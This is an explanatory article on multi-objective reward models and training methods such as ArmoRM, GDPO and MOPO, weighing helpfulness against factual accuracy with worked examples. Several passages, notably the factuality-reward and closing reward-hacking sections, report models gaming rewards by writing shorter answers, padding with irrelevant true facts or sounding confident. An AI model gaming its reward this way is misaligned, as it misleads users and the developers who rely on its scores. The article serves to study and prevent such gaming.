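ArmoRM's training data came from eight datasets and covered 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The network reads the prompt and answer and produces an internal vector $f(x,y)$ at the last token. A final layer $W$ turns this vector into 19 predicted ratings, one per quality. Training minimizes the squared difference from the actual ratings $r$:

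$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^\top f(x,y) - r \big\rVert^2$$

The team trained only the final layer, using ordinary linear regression on a CPU. The rest of the network came from a reward model trained on overall preferences. If that network's internal vector contains little information about whether a date is right, a correctness score computed from it can't contain much either.

A second, much smaller network, called the gate, takes the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. The final score is the sum of the 19 dimension scores, each multiplied by its weight. Safety can therefore count more for a dangerous request, and helpfulness more for a mathematics problem. The gate was trained on ten datasets of preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

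Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights can't cancel that effect. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The single-score model it was built from scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion weights scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved most over the single-score model on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). It added ratings, a gate and more preference data at once, so these figures don't show how much the gate contributed.

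The gate has two weaknesses in handling accuracy. It learns from overall preferences, so if annotators preferred fluent but wrong answers to legal questions, it will learn to give correctness little weight on those questions. It also doesn't take the answer as input, so it can't adjust the weighting when the answer contains an error.

### One pair of answers under three rules

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and a language model writes two answers. The long answer is friendly and covers doses and timing, but wrongly says that the drugs never interact. The short answer says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood-pressure tablets less effective, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A hypothetical reward model gives the long answer 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 5 for accuracy, and the short answer 5 for helpfulness and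 8 for accuracy.

| Rule | Long answer | Brief answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights: helpfulness 0.6, accuracy 0.4 | 7.4 | 6.2 | Long |
| Gate that recognizes a medical question: 0.3 and 0.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | Brief |
| Gate that mistakes it for casual chat: 0.7 and 0.3 | 7.8 | 5.9 | Long |
| Accuracy of at least 6, then highest helpfulness | Fails | 5 | Brief |

With the threshold, the brief answer ranks first however the user phrases the question. But once an answer passes, its accuracy no longer counts, so an answer that scores 9 for helpfulness and 6.1 for accuracy would beat one that scores 8 and 10. The developer also needs a fallback for prompts where every answer fails, such as choosing the most accurate answer or dropping the prompt.

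Thresholds are vulnerable to scoring errors when there are many candidates. If the accuracy score has a typical error of one point, an answer whose true score is 5 has a 16% chance of reaching a threshold of 6. Among eight such answers with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 75%.

In fiction, an accuracy threshold would reject good stories. A sensible approach is to let the prompt determine whether the threshold applies, and to enforce it strictly where it does. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that context determines which constraints are active, and that an active constraint shouldn't be just another term in a weighted sum.

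### Reward models that learn the standard from examples

ArmoRM's list of qualities is fixed once training ends. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces a more flexible successor, ICRM, which infers what the user values from a few example preference pairs before it scores a new pair. With more examples, its accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8%.

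ICRM gives each answer a utility and a confidence score. The difference in utility determines the predicted preference, as in Bradley–Terry, and the confidence scores represent the model's estimate of how much evidence it has. The loss penalises excessive certainty, but less so as the number of examples $N$ grows. At the strongest setting the team tried, the loss for a labelled pair is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer a probability of $(N+1)/(N+2)$, which is 67% with one example and 94% with 16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as this probability approaches 100%.

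ICRM doesn't produce a separate accuracy score that a developer could compare with a threshold. A developer could run it twice, once with examples chosen for accuracy and once with examples chosen for helpfulness, but would need to check that the first run detects errors and doesn't just match the style of the accurate examples.

### What happens when the scores are simply added

Adding up the outputs with fixed weights $v$ turns a model like ArmoRM back into a single-score reward model:

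$$v^\top \big(W^\top f(x,y)\big) = (Wv)^\top f(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is one output with one set of weights. The separate scores are still useful for inspecting the result, but a language model trained on their sum receives no more information than it would from a single score.

Shen and colleagues tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using an equal-weight sum of normalized scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness as the reward. The last column below adds up the three reported results.

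| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| PPO on the sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| Average of separate heads | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |

PPO produced the most helpful model in the table, but truthfulness fell by almost a quarter. Honesty also fell, but by so little that the drop may be partly noise. Since the total rose, PPO seems at first to have optimized the sum as intended, trading truthfulness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

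But the other two methods reached higher totals. If the reported scores are close to the rewards used in training, PPO missed a solution with a higher total reward.

#### Possible causes

One possible cause is that the rewards differ in spread. If helpfulness scores range from 0 to 10 and truthfulness scores from 0 to 1, helpfulness dominates the sum. Shen and colleagues normalized the rewards, which should rule out a simple difference in scale. But if they normalized across the whole dataset, the two rewards could still differ in spread among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers the model has to choose between.

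Suppose helpfulness and truthfulness scores have the same overall variance. Suppose also that differences between answers to the same prompt account for 80% of the variance in helpfulness but only 20% in truthfulness, which depends mostly on how hard the question is. The standard deviation of helpfulness across those answers is then twice that of truthfulness, so helpfulness has about twice the influence.

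One objective may also be easier to improve than another. A model can add headings, steps and a friendly tone to almost any answer, but it can't easily learn new facts from a reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that models often concentrate on the easiest reward regardless of the reward weights.

The three pairwise correlations between the scores are all positive (honesty and truthfulness correlate at 0.744), so they don't explain the result. They imply that an equal-weight sum of the scores correlates at 0.84 with helpfulness, 0.94 with honesty and 0.85 with truthfulness. Choosing existing answers with a high sum should therefore raise all three scores. PPO must have moved the model towards answers whose scores no longer followed these correlations.

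### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO changes how GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, combines several rewards. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from how each compares with the rest. Developers usually add up each answer's rewards, subtract the group's average total and divide by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

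GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results. The table applies both methods to four invented answers, leaving out GDPO's final rescaling across the batch:

| Answer | Helpfulness (0–10) | Share of claims correct | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.2 | +1.10 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | +0.42 | +0.39 |
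| 3 | 4 | 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 | −1.23 | −0.82 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing them reinforces answer 1 the most, even though it is mostly false, while normalizing them first reinforces answer 3 the most. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn sheet music into programs, uses GDPO to avoid the same problem, in which a high-variance reward can dominate even if the developer gives the others substantial weight.

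The usual method can also amplify noise when rewards conflict. Suppose the answer "Sydney" scores 4 for helpfulness and 2.01 for accuracy, while "Canberra" scores 2 and 4. The totals are 6.01 and 6.00. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns this meaningless difference into advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, so training pushes the model towards "Sydney" at full strength. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how, in general, opposing rewards can shrink the spread of their sum towards zero and amplify noise.

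With GDPO, the Sydney and Canberra advantages cancel, and any extra weight on accuracy favours Canberra. But in a group of two, GDPO ignores how far apart the scores are, so accuracy scores of 0.91 and 0.90 have as much influence as scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Larger groups reduce this problem but don't remove it, so the accuracy score has to be precise enough that small differences in score reflect real differences in accuracy.

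Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more answers within a length limit. These two objectives compete somewhat as factual accuracy and helpfulness do, but a program can check a math answer and its length exactly, which it can rarely do for factual accuracy.

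#### Paying for helpfulness only when the answer is accurate

When one objective is much easier than another, Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. For helpfulness $r_H$ and accuracy $r_A$ with a threshold $t$, the helpfulness reward becomes

$$r_H' = \begin{cases} r_H & \text{if } r_A \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, answer 1 in the table loses its helpfulness reward, and its advantage under GDPO falls from −0.20 to −2.52. Answer 3 remains the best, with answer 2 close behind. In Liu and colleagues' tests, conditional rewards improved the priority objective more than increasing its weight did. Adjusting the weights also had more predictable effects once the easy reward was conditional.

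### Setting a minimum and letting training find the weight

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, build the minimum into the training problem. Their method, MOPO, learns directly from preference pairs and doesn't need a reward model. With helpfulness as the main objective and accuracy as the constraint, it solves

$$\max_\pi\; P_H(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_A(\pi) \ge b$$

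where $P_H$ and $P_A$ are the model's average chances of beating a comparison answer on helpfulness and accuracy, $\tau$ controls how closely it stays to the reference model, and $b$ is the required minimum.

The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{(p_H + \lambda p_A)/\tau}$ and rescales, where $p_H$ and $p_A$ are that answer's chances of winning on helpfulness and accuracy. The exponent again contains a weighted sum, but here the algorithm chooses the weight $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ while accuracy is below the minimum and lowers it when accuracy is above the minimum.

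Suppose the reference model gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" equal probability. "Sydney" wins on helpfulness 70% of the time and on accuracy 10% of the time, while "Canberra" wins on helpfulness 40% of the time and on accuracy 90% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$ and no constraint, the model answers "Sydney" 95% of the time. A minimum accuracy of 0.7 raises $\lambda$ to 0.51, and the model then answers "Canberra" 75% of the time.

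The model still answers "Sydney" one time in four because the constraint applies to the average. So important types of prompt need their own constraint, as with any minimum on accuracy.

The practical version of MOPO also resets the minimum during training to a fraction of what the model recently achieved. If that fraction is 0.9 and the model falls to the minimum each time, an initial accuracy of 0.80 could drop to 0.47 after five resets. The resets may help the algorithm explore trade-offs, but a developer with a firm requirement should keep the minimum $b$ fixed.

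The test closest to helpfulness and accuracy used summaries of Reddit posts, with human preference as the main objective and faithfulness to the post as the constraint. Reward models scored the summaries on both. On OpenChat-3.5, the better version of MOPO scored 0.46 for preference and 0.44 for faithfulness. MODPO scored 0.41 and 0.39, and DPO trained only on the pairs where both objectives agreed scored 0.35 and 0.37. But on the much smaller phi-1.5, another method, PARM, did at least as well as MOPO, with 0.47 and 0.49.

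### Using the scores to guide generation

Scores can also improve answers without further training. In Shen and colleagues' version, the language model writes five candidates for the next sentence or paragraph, a reward model scores each one together with the text so far, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes part of the answer. The process then repeats. The first four rows below show the untrained model, and the rest show the model with separate heads.

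| Model | Guided by | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Untrained | Helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Untrained | Honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
| Untrained | Truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |
| Separate heads | Nothing | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |
| Separate heads | Helpfulness | 0.717 | 0.455 | 0.389 |
| Separate heads | Honesty | 0.697 | 0.520 | 0.411 |
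| Separate heads | Truthfulness | 0.683 | 0.487 | 0.363 |

In the second row, guidance by helpfulness alone made the untrained model almost as helpful as PPO did (0.671 compared with 0.676). It also raised truthfulness to 0.279, whereas PPO lowered it to 0.146 even though its reward included truthfulness. High helpfulness scores evidently don't require a loss of truthfulness. Guidance chooses among answers the model might have written anyway, while PPO can move the model towards unusual answers that happen to score well.

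These gains probably overstate the real improvement, because reward models trained on the same kind of data both guided the answers and scored them. In mathematics, which provides a stricter test, guidance by an accuracy scorer raised the share of correct answers from 68.5% to 76.3%, and a scorer that also estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer raised it to 79.9%. Engagement fell from 51.3% to 47.2% with the first scorer and to 45.5% with the second, so guiding answers by one score can lower another.

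Shen and colleagues also made half of the choices at random to test how well the method works with a poor scorer. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.5%, which they describe as keeping 94.9% of the original score. However, only about half of the gain over the unguided model remained, roughly as expected when half of the choices are random.

The extra text makes guided generation slower. In a test on mathematics problems, it took 39 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for choosing candidates at random. To avoid a longer delay, the software has to continue from the model's saved internal state after each choice. When it instead pasted the chosen text back into the prompt and reread everything, guided generation took 165 seconds. On the UltraFeedback prompts, rereading the text also lowered helpfulness from 0.575 to 0.469, even without guidance.

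Guidance can't supply a fact that is missing from every candidate. If all five candidates name Sydney as the capital of Australia, an accuracy scorer can at best choose the least confident one.

### Factuality rewards that discourage saying little

A reward based only on the share of correct claims gives a perfect score to an answer with one safe claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes models that exploited this by writing much shorter answers. When the reward also increased with the number of correct claims, a model exploited it by adding correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law.

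The paper's solution combines precision, detail and relevance. If an answer makes $T$ claims and a checker finds support for $F$ of them, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a judge model finds the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table uses invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$ as illustrative weights:

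| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Full answer | 18 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| Padded with guesses | 30 | 50 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Correct but off topic | 29 | 30 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.28 |

The single safe claim would rank first on precision alone, with 100%. Here it ranks last, and the relevance term places the full answer above the off-topic one.

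The paper presents the 1 added to $T$ as a way to avoid dividing by zero, but adding it also discourages short answers. An answer with one correct claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with fifty scores 0.98. Even without the detail term, a model that knows ten relevant facts scores higher if it states all of them.

The weight on detail also determines how sure the model should be before it adds a claim. For the full answer in the table, another claim raises the expected reward only if it is at least 77% likely to be correct. This threshold is 86% with no detail term and 55% with $\lambda = 0.5$. Setting $\lambda$ too high therefore rewards the model for guessing. These figures assume that adding the claim doesn't change the relevance judge's verdict.

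Across six tests of long answers, the trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts. A judge preferred its answers to the starting model's more than half the time. The training used a faster version of the claim checker that later measured the hallucination rate, so the two may share some blind spots. The faster version took under five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes, which made it practical to check every answer during training.

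The same paper shows how to use claim precision to choose DPO pairs from ten answers to each prompt. The method keeps the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided the difference is more than 0.1 and the answers' lengths are within about 10% of each other. Without the length rule, the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model could learn to be brief instead of accurate.

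Other rewards discourage short answers in different ways. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses a checklist of facts prepared for each question before training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the model's reasoning steps to a reward for the correct final answer. A model can't earn the final-answer reward by saying nothing, but it can raise its average factuality by adding trivial true steps. If one of five steps is false, the average is 0.8, and five more true steps would raise it to 0.9.

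### When every score reflects the same impression

Separate scores help only if they measure different things. A judge who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, including accuracy, without checking the facts. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A reward model trained on such ratings learns to predict the judge's general impression in all 19 of its scores.

High correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because a false answer is often less helpful. Shen and colleagues' guidance results suggest one more strongly. On both models, guidance by the honesty score produced more truthful answers than guidance by the truthfulness score, which should have done best. With separate heads, even guidance by helpfulness produced higher truthfulness (0.389) than guidance by truthfulness (0.363). The truthfulness scorer may be noisier, especially on unfinished answers, but its score clearly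 isn't a clean measure of a separate quality.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined ArmoRM's internal vectors for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, and the closest pair was only 17° apart. However, the parts of the network that contributed most to the score differed more between qualities in ArmoRM than in a single-score reward model. ArmoRM therefore seems to partly separate the qualities.

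A halo effect can make an accuracy threshold select the wrong answer. Suppose the accuracy score in the ibuprofen example is the average of an answer's accuracy and the general impression it makes. The long answer deserves 5 for accuracy and 9 for impression, so it scores 7. The brief answer deserves 8 for accuracy but only 3 for impression, so it scores 5.5. A threshold of 6 would accept the false long answer and reject the true brief one.

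The ArmoRM team subtracted verbosity from its other reward scores, but this is only a partial remedy, because scores that are uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback may still correlate with it on medical questions. Subtracting helpfulness from accuracy in the same way would go too far, because the more helpful of two equally accurate answers would get a lower accuracy score.

To test the accuracy score directly, a developer can change one important fact in a correct answer and leave everything else alone. The score should fall sharply. If it barely moves, the developer should replace it with a claim-by-claim check, even if the reward model scores well on a general benchmark.

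#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without improving the quality the score is supposed to measure. A halo makes this easier, because one trick, such as a confident tone, can raise several scores at once. Nadaf tested ArmoRM with pairs of answers that differed in one trait and found that it rewarded confidence and formatting, while another reward model penalized both. Two pairs for each trait are too few to support a conclusion about ArmoRM, but the results give developers a reason to test their own reward models.

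Logging each score separately during training makes some problems visible. In Shen and colleagues' PPO run, the truthfulness score fell, so a developer watching it could have stopped the run or raised the score's weight. Reward hacking is harder to detect because the accuracy score keeps rising, so the developer also needs to check a sample of new answers against a reference every few hundred steps. If the accuracy score rises while the share of correct claims stays level or falls, further training on that score will probably make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.
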